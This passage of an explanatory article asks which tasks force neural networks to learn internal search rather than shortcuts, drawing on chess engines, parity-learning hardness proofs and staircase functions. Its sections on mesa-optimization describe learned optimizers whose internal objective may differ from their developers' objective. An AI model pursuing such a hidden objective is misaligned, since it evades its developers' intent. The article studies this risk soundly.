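# Which tasks force neural networks to learn search rather than shortcuts

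## What search, amortized answers and learned optimizers are

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often many millions of them. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a collection of examples. People choose the examples and the measure of success, but they don't choose how the finished network arrives at its answers, and two networks with the same score can work quite differently inside. One may generate several possible answers, judge each and keep the best, while another may go straight from question to answer without generating alternatives. Researchers in learning theory, interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) and AI safety have all asked which tasks, if any, push training towards the first kind of network.

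Two chess players can choose the same move by different methods. A player with time on her clock works out that if her knight captures, the pawn will recapture and her rook can give mate, but if she moves her queen first, the king escapes. She compares the two lines and moves the knight. Her opponent, in the same position, would move the knight because it looks right, having learned from thousands of earlier games what to play in such positions. An onlooker who sees only the move can't tell which method produced it.

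Search is computation that represents several candidate answers for one input, evaluates them and selects among them, in sequence or in parallel. An amortized solution is a direct mapping from input to answer, learned in training, that compares no candidates when it runs. The term is borrowed from accounting because the computation needed to work out good answers is done in training and spread over every later use. The *Tutorial on amortized optimization for learning to optimize over continuous domains* (2022) describes using such methods when someone must repeatedly solve similar instances of one problem.

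Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, uses both amortized answers and search. Its network proposes moves in a single pass, and Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament in which the network alone had an Elo rating (the standard scale of chess strength) of 2292, while Leela with 400 simulations of tree search per move reached 2858. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network with 270 million weights to predict how the engine Stockfish 16 would rate each move. Without tree search during play, this network reached 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. Stockfish needed the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing to produce the ratings used for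 training.

### How networks learn and run

Gradient descent, the usual training method, computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error on a batch of examples. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times (10 million for the network of Ruoss and colleagues). Because each step is small and local, gradient descent may never reach a very good setting of the weights if no path of mostly decreasing error leads there.

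A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The input goes through a fixed number of layers, unless the network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly. Most networks in this field are transformers, the non-recurrent design behind today's language models, in which a mechanism called attention lets each position in the input gather information from the others. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela transformer with 15 layers, which therefore has 15 successive rounds of computation in which to analyze a chess position.

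Language models can compute for longer than a single forward pass. They generate text one word-piece at a time, using a forward pass for each, and each piece becomes part of the next input. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model generates and then uses as input before giving its final answer. A model could therefore compare three chess moves in writing even if no single forward pass compares them.

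In-context learning is inferring a rule from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Given "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 10 → 21, 8 →", a model that continues with 17 has inferred "double it and add one" at run time, whereas networks normally learn rules during training.

### Direct and amortized optimization

The researcher Beren Millidge drew the line between the two chess players mathematically in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post he wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture. Direct optimization computes a response to the situation at hand, on the fly, and tree search is his standard example. Amortized optimization learns a function from a dataset of problems and their solutions, then applies that function to new problems. His formulas come from statistics, where the problem is to infer unknown parameters θ from a data point x. The direct version is:

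θ∗ = argmin_θ KL[ q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ) ]

Here p is a probability model that ties data to parameters, q is the current guess about the parameters, and KL is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. "Argmin" means "the value that makes this smallest". The amortized version is:

φ∗ = argmin_φ E_D [ L(θ∗, f_φ(x)) ]

D is a dataset of data points x paired with their solutions θ∗, and f_φ is a network with weights φ. L is the error between the network's output and the solution, and E_D averages that error over the dataset. The important difference is that minimization starts from scratch for every new x in the first formula, but happens only once, during training, in the second, after which a new x needs just one evaluation of f_φ.

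A commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* found its statistical notation confusing and suggested a plainer version. A direct optimizer returns g(x) = argmin L(y) over all the actions y it can explore, while an amortized one returns g(x) = f_φ(x), with φ already fitted to a dataset. This version suits chess better, since the actions are the moves the engine has time to examine and L measures how bad each one looks.

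Millidge points out that direct and amortized optimizers would give different results even with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one would find the best possible summary of its training data, which may not contain the best solution. A direct optimizer also needs less data. In chess, it can work from the rules and a great deal of computing, while an amortized one needs millions of games. In practice, engineers combine the two. Leela's network determines which moves the tree search examines first, which lets the search skip most of the tree.

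### Learned optimizers, and who does the searching

The term from AI safety for a trained network that does its own optimizing is "mesa-optimizer", which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, coined from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta". They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". The training procedure is the base optimizer. If it produces a network that fits the same definition, that network is a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. (Some machine-learning papers use "learned optimizer" for a network whose job is to tune other networks. Hubinger and colleagues set that case aside.)

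Whether a network is a learned optimizer depends on what it computes internally, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm to do so; its designer did the optimizing. Similarly, a network that plays as if it wanted to win may only be repeating what won before. Learned optimizers are a safety concern because their internal objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, and it may differ from the objective their developers used.

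A network is a learned optimizer only if it compares candidates within its own computation, for the position it is given. Leela's training and play also involve searches outside the network, which are easy to mistake for the network's own. Gradient descent searches through possible weights. Leela's developers use tree search to generate training games, and they train the network to imitate the choices of that search. In tournaments, the engine again runs a tree search that uses the network.

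Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a choice of where to do the work. The base optimizer can do it in advance, producing a network of finely tuned rules of thumb, or the network can do it afresh on each input. Tic-tac-toe needs no run-time search, since simple rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favor search under certain conditions, such as varied environments.

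### Parity, shortcuts and three separate questions

Chess is too complicated for proofs, so theorists often use a much smaller task called parity, which is to decide whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd. In k-sparse parity, only k of the n bits count, and the learner isn't told which. For example, suppose the first, third and fifth bits of 1 0 1 1 0 count. They are 1, 1 and 0, so the number of 1s is even and the answer is 0. Flipping the fifth bit would change the answer to 1, but flipping the second would have no effect. A learner who knows only that three of the five bits count has ten possible triples to tell apart.

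The obvious way to compute the parity of a string of bits is to read it bit by bit and flip a switch at every 1, which takes as many steps as there are bits. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a quicker way: for any given length, a single transformer layer can count all the 1s at once and then check whether the total is odd. The paper defines a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. Such a shortcut can be exactly correct in theory, but the ones the paper's networks learned did poorly on lengths that were not in their training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. A definition that covers both is a learned solution that does less work than the procedure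 the task appears to require, and that may fail on inputs unlike the training data. The bit-by-bit method isn't search either, because it doesn't compare alternatives, even though it takes many steps.

Parity also helps distinguish three questions that people often confuse. Can the network represent a solution, meaning that some setting of its weights computes the right answer? Can gradient training find that setting? Does the solution that training finds perform a search when it runs?

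A transformer of fixed depth can represent parity, but this depends on the kind of attention it uses. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), Hahn proved in 2020 that a simplified fixed-depth transformer cannot compute parity if its attention can pick out only one position at a time. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention that can compute it.

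Finding the solution is another matter. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes parity as extremely difficult to train on transformers to any high accuracy, even though they can express it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) puts a theorem behind this. A transformer with random starting weights almost surely has many inputs on which flipping any one bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, and the paper proves it unlearnable in its framework once the strings are long enough. The form of training matters too: *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) pairs a hardness result for training without intermediate steps with an efficient method that uses them. (Theorists trace much of the difficulty to how little an averaged gradient reveals about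 which bits count, and they make this precise with "statistical queries", requests for averages over the data.)

The known solution to parity involves no search at run time. Once the weights encode which bits count, the network adds them up. So a task can be very hard to learn even when a network can represent a solution that involves no search. A network can also search without having learned to. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, whose designers built a tree search into the network's structure.

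Ruoss and colleagues showed that a transformer can represent a strong chess player and that gradient descent can find it. They did not show that the trained network does no search. They use "without search" to mean that the code around the network does no search, and they note that transformers may learn to unroll repeated computation across their layers.

### What "forced" would mean

A task forces a network to learn search if every high-scoring solution that training can reach uses search. One trained network that scores well without search is enough to show that a task doesn't force it. Finding search inside a network shows only that training can produce it.

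The definition needs the words "can reach" because without them no task would force a network to learn search. Liu and colleagues observe that a network of constant depth can always memorize the answer to every possible input if it is extremely wide. Any claim that a task forces search therefore assumes a limit on the network's size and some account of which solutions gradient descent can find. Hubinger and colleagues call the latter "reachability", meaning that performance must improve more or less steadily along some path to the solution. An optimizer may be hard to reach because a partly formed one may perform no better than none.

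"Scores well" does not specify a threshold. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network rated 2299 in their tournament, while Stockfish, given 1.5 seconds per position, rated 2935. Someone could consistently hold that reaching 2299 needs no search but reaching 2935 does. The choice of inputs also matters, because a mapping that works on familiar positions may fail on unusual ones.

Most arguments for learned optimizers support a weaker claim than this. Hubinger and colleagues write of "a pull towards mesa-optimization", which is a claim about what training tends to find. It could be true even if no task forces a network to learn search.

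### Why the boundary is blurred

Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that there was no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and search is hard to define too. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier, which narrows a huge range of possible images down to one label, layer by layer. Few people would call that search, but the last layer does score every label, and the highest score wins. Search can surely run in parallel, so scoring all the labels at once doesn't disqualify the classifier. The sensible reading is that evaluating a candidate means working something out about it, such as what would follow from a knight move in chess, and that the result has to affect the choice. A list of final scores doesn't meet that standard by itself.

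The strongest chess program from Ruoss and colleagues is a borderline case between search and amortized answers. It runs the network once for each legal move, about thirty times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted value. The program as a whole searches one move deep, but each evaluation may be entirely amortized.

Search can also be partial. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network represents future moves along the best line of play, but they did not test whether it compares that line with others, and they use the word "search" only for that comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that the network does consider several lines. A search can also go through things other than possible answers. NicholasKees and janus point out that a chess player may search through threats,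 each of which any good plan must deal with, without ever listing whole plans. An investigator who looked inside such a player for a list of moves would find none and could wrongly conclude that it wasn't searching.

Some systems combine search with learned heuristics. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second per move. She has no time for a tree search, but her instincts come from years of them, and she may occasionally check a line or two. The post predicts that networks will also be messy collections of heuristics with some search-like parts, and that they will differ from one another by degree. The chess network Leela fits this description fairly well. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of chess puzzles in which Leela's look-ahead works normally and its middle layers favour the winning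 move, but its final output is a different and usually quieter move. They recovered 71.7% of those solutions by steering the network against its learned preference for safe play.

The requirement of an explicit objective can also make a network hard to classify. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and presents it as a real mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and something like a learned value function. The network's preference for shorter paths is implicit in the way plans grow and compete, rather than represented as a quantity to minimize, so whether the network meets the 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented".

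## Why gradient training struggles to find a hidden parity

Suppose a network has to learn the parity of ten bits hidden among a hundred, training on random bit strings labeled with the correct answers. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten bits. Linear algebra can identify them from little more than a hundred examples, but an ordinary network would probably still do no better than chance after many more. The usual explanation is that averaged gradients contain almost no information about the hidden bits. This is mostly right, but there are exceptions, and ordinary networks do learn parities that depend on only a few bits.

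### Learning from averages alone

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, formalized learning from averages as a way to handle mislabeled data. If each label has some fixed chance of being wrong, no single example is reliable, but the errors shift an average by a predictable amount that a learner can correct for. So Kearns defined a learner that never sees individual examples and can only make statistical queries.

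A query consists of a tolerance τ and a function q that takes an input x and its label y. The reply is some number within τ of the average of q over all the data. For example, a query can measure how often y matches the third bit of x. If the true figure is 50% and τ is 0.01, the reply can be anything from 49% to 51%. The learner may choose each query based on earlier replies.

Kearns found that nearly every class of rules then known to be efficiently learnable from examples was also efficiently learnable from statistical queries, with the notable exception of parity. His proof that parity can't be learned efficiently this way is based on how much information the replies contain, so it holds however much computation the learner does between queries and needs no unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

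### Why each query rules out so few candidates

The argument is easier to follow if the bits are +1 and −1, with −1 standing for what was a 1 before. The parity of a set S of positions is then a product:

χ_S(x) = ∏_{i∈S} x_i

The parity equals +1 when the number of −1s in S is even and −1 when it is odd. We assume that every input string is equally likely.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. When we multiply χ_S by χ_T, every bit that belongs to both sets cancels, because its square is 1. That leaves the product of the bits that belong to exactly one of the sets, which is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. Therefore

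E[χ_S(x) χ_T(x)] = 0 whenever S ≠ T

In the earlier five-bit example, the parity depended on the first, third and fifth bits. Someone who guesses the first, third and fourth has two of the three right, but the product of the two parities is x₄x₅, which averages to zero, so the guessed parity matches the true one exactly half the time. Likewise, a learner who has found nine of ten hidden bits gets no sign of being close.

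A cleverer query than "how good is this guess?" doesn't help much, because any query boils down to a correlation. Since y is always +1 or −1, we can write

q(x, y) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]·y

The first half doesn't involve the label, so its average is the same whatever S is. Call the function that multiplies y in the second half h(x). If q stays between −1 and 1, so does h, and everything the reply can reveal about S is in the single number E[h(x) χ_S(x)]. (This splitting is a lemma of Bshouty and Feldman, which Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, presents in a survey of the field.)

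The next step is Parseval's identity. Because parities are mutually uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes, and Pythagoras's theorem applies to them:

Σ_S (E[h(x) χ_S(x)])² = E[h(x)²] ≤ 1

So the squared correlations between h and all the parities sum to at most 1. If h's correlation with m different parities is larger than τ in absolute value, those parities alone contribute more than mτ² to the sum, so m can't exceed 1/τ². Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, state the same fact as an average. Over any family of parities, the mean squared correlation with h is at most one divided by the size of the family.

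Now suppose that whoever answers the queries reports a correlation of zero whenever the tolerance allows it. That reply is acceptable for every candidate except the 1/τ² or fewer that correlate with h by more than τ, so those are the only candidates the learner can rule out. There are C(n, k) candidates, the number of ways to choose k bits from n. To get down to one, the learner needs about

C(n, k) · τ² queries

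Adapting the queries to earlier replies doesn't help, because the replies are always the same and the learner could have listed the queries in advance. If S is random, the chance that Q queries rule S in is at most Q/(τ² C(n, k)), so luck doesn't help much either. A rough answer can't cover several candidates at once, because a function that agrees with one parity on 90% of inputs must disagree with every other parity on at least 40%.

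With n = 100, k = 10 and τ = 0.01, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates. Each query rules out at most 10,000 of them, so the learner needs more than 1.7 billion queries. With only three hidden bits there are 161,700 candidates and the bound drops to about 16 queries, while with five bits it is about 7,500. For any fixed k the bound grows as a power of n, which is difficult but manageable. It becomes impractical only when k grows with n.

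Kearns considered all 2ⁿ parities, with no restriction on k. He showed that if the target is a random parity, the correct reply to any yes-or-no query has variance at most 1/2ⁿ⁺², so the reply is almost the same number whichever parity is the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the corresponding count for correlation queries, roughly 2ⁿτ².

Parity is an extreme case, but other kinds of rules are also hard to learn because they can express parities. Reyzin's survey shows that a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests) with about n nodes can compute a parity of log n bits. Since there are many ways to choose those bits, decision trees as a class aren't efficiently learnable from statistical queries either. The same is true of finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time.

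### The same problem as a system of equations

A learner that can look at individual examples has a much easier time. Go back to bits that are 0 or 1, and let s₁ to s₅ be unknowns, with sᵢ = 1 if the i-th bit counts and 0 if it doesn't. The string 1 0 1 1 0 with the answer 0 then gives the equation

s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 (mod 2)

where "mod 2" means that only odd or even matters. Each further example gives another equation, and five independent ones determine all five unknowns. The method for solving them is Gaussian elimination, the one students learn for ordinary simultaneous equations: add equations together until each unknown stands alone.

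In general, n independent equations are enough. Random strings sometimes repeat information, so the learner needs a few extra examples. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) puts the number of extras at around log n. An online essay, *The subset parity learning problem*, uses 2n examples to be safe and notes that the running time grows at most as the cube of n. For a hundred bits, that is roughly a million elementary operations, which a laptop finishes almost instantly.

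Even fewer examples would be enough to identify the hidden set, although checking every candidate would be slow. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, and 1.7 × 10¹³ is about 2⁴⁴, so about 44 examples plus a few spare would usually leave only the right set. The examples therefore contain plenty of information about the hidden bits, but the learner loses almost all of it when it replaces them with averages.

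Elimination relies on every equation being exactly right, because one wrong label spoils every sum that includes it. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) gives an algorithm for parities with randomly flipped labels that runs in slightly less than exponential time. Reyzin notes that most researchers believe no efficient algorithm exists for this problem. A learner that works from averages tolerates noise well but is very slow on parity, even without noise.

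### Why a gradient behaves like a statistical query

A gradient is the derivative of the error, averaged over a batch of examples. For given weights, that derivative is a function of the input and its label, so its average is the kind of quantity a statistical query returns. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) describes this as the usual way to apply Kearns's result to neural networks.

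The connection is easiest to see with a simple measure of error, L = −E[y · f(x)], which falls as the network's output f(x) becomes more correlated with the label. Its derivative with respect to a weight w is

∂L/∂w = −E[y · ∂f(x)/∂w]

Since y is the hidden parity χ_S(x), this is a correlation between χ_S and a function that depends only on the network's current weights. If we scale that function to lie between −1 and 1, Parseval's identity applies as before, and at most 1/τ² candidate sets can give a derivative larger than τ in magnitude. For every other candidate, the network gets almost the same gradient as it would from coin-flip labels.

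Batch size determines the tolerance τ, because an average over m random examples is typically off by about 1/√m. A batch of 10,000 therefore corresponds to a τ of around 0.01. Larger batches reduce the number of queries needed, but they increase the number of examples per query by the same factor. If each query uses a fresh batch of 1/τ² examples, then C(n, k)τ² queries need about C(n, k) examples in total, whatever τ is, so the learner gains essentially nothing over trying every candidate.

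This arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because a network gets an average for every weight from the same batch. By count alone, a network with a million weights could collect 1.7 billion replies in about 1,700 steps. Abbe and Sandon also point out that if a network is large enough, its first layer can contain the product of every possible set of k bits from the start, so gradient descent only has to learn which product to use. But the designer then has to build every candidate into the architecture, which is feasible for sets of three bits out of a hundred but impractical for sets of ten.

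*The subset parity learning problem* compares the learner to someone hunting for treasure on a desert island with a box that says "warmer" or "colder". The box is truthful with minuscule probability and otherwise answers at random, so its answers contain a trace of information but too little to be useful in practice. The essay also points out that gradient descent has no useful halfway solutions to pass through, which matters beyond parity. This is an unusually clear failure of what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability.

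### Exceptions to the bound

The proof lets the party answering the queries choose the least helpful reply within the tolerance, whereas the errors in real batches are random. Reyzin describes a version of the model, due to Yang, that partly closes this gap by answering each query with the average over a fresh random sample. A learner in that model still needs a total number of examples at least proportional to the number of mutually uncorrelated candidates.

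The bigger gap is that gradient descent isn't always restricted to averages. With a batch of one, every weight's update comes from the same single example, so a suitably arranged network could store that example in its weights and later combine it with others. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that if some efficient algorithm can learn a family of rules from examples, then some network can also learn it by gradient descent on one example at a time. The network has a reasonable size and specially chosen starting weights, which don't depend on which rule is correct. For parity, training such a network in effect runs Gaussian elimination.

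The same paper shows how the exception disappears as batches grow. For gradient descent with a little random noise of size σ added to each step, the probability of a wrong answer on a new input is at least

1/2 − (J/σ) · (1/m + P)^{1/4}

Here m is the batch size, and J is the sum of the sizes of the gradients the network would get from random labels. P is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn target rules. For k-sparse parities, P is about 1/C(n, k), or 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the running example. When m is very large, the last factor is only about 0.0005, so the error stays close to 1/2 unless J/σ is large. When m is 1, the factor is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative. The specially built networks succeed in this case.

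Nobody trains networks like that in practice, but the result shows that "gradient descent can't learn parity" is false without further conditions. Gradient descent can't learn parity efficiently if it relies on noisy averages or, as far as anyone has seen, if the network starts from ordinary random weights and the parity depends on many bits.

The inputs matter as well. All of this assumes uniformly random strings, and networks can learn parities quickly when the data give the hidden bits away, for instance because those bits tend to share the same value. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, list several results of this kind. Abbe and Sandon suspected in 2018 that most practical tasks are closer to this friendlier case. The objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left corner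 is blue, and a random network already responds a little to blue corners. That gives training somewhere to start. (The bound also concerns end-to-end training on one secret set, not training on intermediate steps or inferring a parity from examples in a prompt.)

### One fixed parity

The counting argument shows that no learner using averages can learn most of the candidate parities, but it doesn't show that any particular parity is hard. Someone who knows in advance that only the first ten bits count can build a network that computes their parity. If all n bits count, there is only one candidate, so one might expect a network to learn it easily.

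In a 2018 paper, Abbe and Sandon trained a neural network to determine whether the number of black squares in a 13 × 13 grid was even or odd. Each square was black with probability one half. The network had three hidden layers of 128 units and trained on 1,000 images. It eventually fitted the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The same 1,000 images would have been more than enough to find the parity by Gaussian elimination, since a parity of 169 bits has only 169 unknowns.

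Symmetry explains some cases of this kind. A network's random starting weights are drawn the same way for every bit, so a particular set of 85 squares should be about as hard as a random set of the same size, and the counting argument covers random sets. But there is only one set of all 169 squares, so the symmetry argument doesn't help there. Shoshani and Shamir credit Abbe and Boix-Adsera with pointing out this problem in 2022 and solving it for sets of intermediate size.

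Shoshani and Shamir then proved a hardness result for every individual parity with enough bits, including the full one. They considered networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the bits and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network can represent the parity of a set S exactly with |S| + 1 units. They trained it, on paper, with the correlation error from above, under which a useless network scores 0 and a perfect one −1. The starting weights were Gaussian, meaning drawn from a bell curve, and every step included some Gaussian noise. After T steps, with high probability, the score is still within

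exp(−|S|/18)

of zero, unless the number of steps or another quantity such as the network's width is exponentially large in |S|.

The proof again relies on the gradients being small. A ReLU unit switches on when its weighted sum is positive, and the gradient for its weights depends on how strongly that on-off pattern correlates with the parity. Shoshani and Shamir showed that for random Gaussian weights the average squared correlation is less than 6·exp(−|S|/4). The training signal is therefore much smaller than the added noise, and the weights move at random. If the weights were equal, the unit would take a simple majority vote of the bits, whose correlation with the full parity shrinks only like one over the square root of the number of bits.

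The theorem explains the pattern well but doesn't accurately predict the parity size at which it begins. With noise of size 1, a million steps and a network just wide enough to represent the answer, its conditions hold only for full parities of more than about 2,200 bits, whereas real networks already fail at 169 bits. It also covers only one architecture and one measure of error. A narrow result is expected, though, because any theorem about a fixed parity has to exclude learners with the answer built in.

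The full parity is an awkward case for the question of search, because it is hard to learn even though there is only one candidate. As with a hidden parity, the answer depends on many bits jointly, and no smaller group of them gives any information about it, so a network with random weights has no partial signal to build on.

### What ordinary networks manage

None of these results rules out learning when k is small, and in 2022 Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to the bound. They trained networks on parities of two, three or four bits hidden among 10, 20 or 30, with new random examples at every step. The main test covered 15 kinds of network, from two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units to single neurons with unusual activation functions. Batches ranged from one example to 1,024.

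For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Small transformers also learned, but less reliably, and they needed batches of at least 16. There are 27,405 ways to choose four bits from 30, so the networks weren't beating the bound. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, as the bound would suggest. That is still better than a blind search over weights, which would have taken time exponential in n, even though the networks had no information that only a few bits mattered.

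The training curves were strange. Accuracy stayed at around 50% for most of the run and then shot up to 100%. The obvious interpretation is that gradient descent stumbles about at random until it happens to hit the right set of bits, but Barak and colleagues found several things wrong with it:

- A random search is most likely to succeed on its very first try and would sometimes finish early. In a million runs, none did.
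- How long a run took depended mainly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network happened to see.
- Making the network much wider should have sped things up, since it amounts to making more guesses at once. With up to three million hidden units, the improvement soon leveled off.

Their explanation starts with the first gradient. Take a ReLU unit whose weights all equal 1, so that it acts as a majority vote, switching on when at least half of the bits are +1. Apart from its sign, the gradient for the i-th weight is the correlation between that vote and χ_S(x)·xᵢ. Multiplying by xᵢ leaves a parity of k − 1 bits if the i-th bit is one of the hidden k, and a parity of k + 1 bits if it isn't. A majority vote correlates slightly more with the smaller parity, so the gradient is slightly larger in magnitude for the weights on the hidden bits than for the rest.

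The difference is of order n^{−(k−1)/2}, and detecting it takes around n^{k−1} examples. For four bits among 30, that is 27,000, up to a constant factor. This fits the Parseval argument. A majority vote treats all bits alike, so it divides its limited total correlation evenly among all sets of a given size, and every candidate gets a faint but nonzero signal. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with suitable starting weights and batches of about n^k examples will learn the parity this way, with the hidden bits standing out after a single step. They did not prove this for small batches or for the usual random starting weights, although both worked in their experiments.

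With smaller batches, each step adds a little signal and a lot of noise, and the signal accumulates. Accuracy stays flat during this buildup because the output is useless until the weights on the hidden bits are clearly larger than the others, but the progress is visible in the weights. Barak and colleagues tracked how far the fastest-moving weight was from its starting value, and found that this distance grew steadily during the long flat stretch, faster than it would have on random labels. For a simplified network, they proved that when the input is long, the error stays above 49% for nearly all of the training time, so a flat training curve is weak evidence that a network isn't learning.

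One of the networks, with 100 hidden units, also learned the parity of three bits among 50 when 49% of the labels were flipped at random. Ordinary training seems to work by averaging. It almost certainly doesn't carry out Gaussian elimination, as the special networks of Abbe and Sandon do, because Gaussian elimination would fail on data this noisy.

It is less clear how far this success extends. On larger problems, the number of steps grew faster than the small cases suggested, and Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift during training in ways that obscure the original signal. None of their experiments came near the scale of ten hidden bits among a hundred. Where training succeeded, the weight updates alone distinguished the hidden set from the other candidates. The trained single-neuron networks had large weights on the hidden bits and small ones elsewhere, and they computed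 the answer directly from the hidden bits.

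## Whether hardness of learning leads to search at run time

The results on parity do not show that a network must learn to search. The argument that they do starts from Hubinger and colleagues' view that the same work can be done in training or at run time. If gradient descent can't work out the hidden bits in advance, the argument goes, the network will have to do so on every input. However, training does get past the bound in several ways, and each could in principle produce a network that searches.

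### Why the bound doesn't favor search

The lower bound limits how well training can learn a function, however the network computes it. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves a version for any differentiable model that treats each example separately and learns from averaged, slightly inaccurate gradients, as long as the gradients aren't enormous. This includes networks with a tree search built into their layers, such as TreeQN. If TreeQN were trained on the parity of ten bits hidden among a hundred, its averaged gradients would be nearly uninformative, like those of any other network. So a hard parity prevents gradient descent from finding direct and searching solutions alike, and doesn't favor either kind.

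A run-time search also could not identify the right set of ten bits from the input, which is an unlabeled string of a hundred bits. The network could compute the parity of every set of ten, but about half would be odd and half even, with no sign of which set to use. That information is in the labeled examples, which affect the finished network only through its weights.

A separate objection would apply even if training succeeded. A network that has learned a fixed parity just combines the k hidden bits, as the single-neuron networks of Barak and colleagues did, and this is equally simple however long the bits took to find. Any search happened during training, and the finished network is an amortized solution. A fixed parity is very hard to find but easy to apply, whereas chess is closer to the reverse, since its rules fit on a page but every position is a new problem.

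### Targets that build up one variable at a time

A small change to the target can make the hidden bits much easier to find. With bits written as +1 and −1, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compared two functions of the same four hidden bits:

h₁ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

h₂ = z₁z₂z₃z₄

The first is known as a staircase, and the second is an ordinary parity. Gradient descent using one new example per step needs about n³ steps to learn the parity but only about n to learn the staircase, where n is the number of input bits. When the function depends on four bits among 30, that is roughly 27,000 steps for the parity and 30 for the staircase.

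The staircase is easier because z₁ correlates with the label by itself, so the weights on that bit begin to grow immediately. Once the network responds to z₁, the product z₁z₂ contains only one unknown bit, so z₂ becomes easy to find. The same happens with z₃ and z₄. With the bare parity, the network has to find all four bits at once.

Abbe and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call the leap. Write down the products that make up the target, in whatever order is most favorable, and count how many new variables each product introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts:

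Leap(h) = min over orderings of max_i |S_i \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_{i−1})|

Here S_i is the set of variables in the i-th product. The staircase has leap 1 and the four-bit parity has leap 4. The function z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ also has leap 4, because its products introduce one, two and four new variables in turn.

They conjecture that an ordinary network learns almost any target that depends on a few bits in about n^{max(Leap−1, 1)} steps. They proved a version for certain targets on Gaussian inputs, using a two-layer network trained one layer at a time. They also trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100 bits, with the target z₁ + z₁⋯z₅ + z₁⋯z₉ + z₁⋯z₁₄. The error fell in stages separated by long plateaus, as the network learned the four products in order. The largest leap in that target is 5, whereas the parity of the same fourteen bits alone would have leap 14.

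The extra terms help only during training. The trained network evaluates one fixed function of the hidden bits, as it would for a parity. If many real tasks have this kind of structure, as Abbe and Sandon suspected, gradient descent can learn them without encountering the difficulty that was supposed to make search necessary.

### Training on written steps

Another way past the bound is to keep the parity as it is and train the network on intermediate results. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* arranges these in a binary tree, in which every node is the product of the two nodes below it. Suppose that 8 of 16 bits count, at positions 1, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 13 and 16, and that on one input their values are +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1 and +1. The tree then adds seven values, numbered from 17:

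x₁₇ = x₁x₄ = −1, x₁₈ = x₆x₇ = +1, x₁₉ = x₉x₁₂ = +1, x₂₀ = x₁₃x₁₆ = −1

x₂₁ = x₁₇x₁₈ = −1, x₂₂ = x₁₉x₂₀ = −1

x₂₃ = x₂₁x₂₂ = +1

Four of the eight bits are −1, which is an even number, so +1 is correct.

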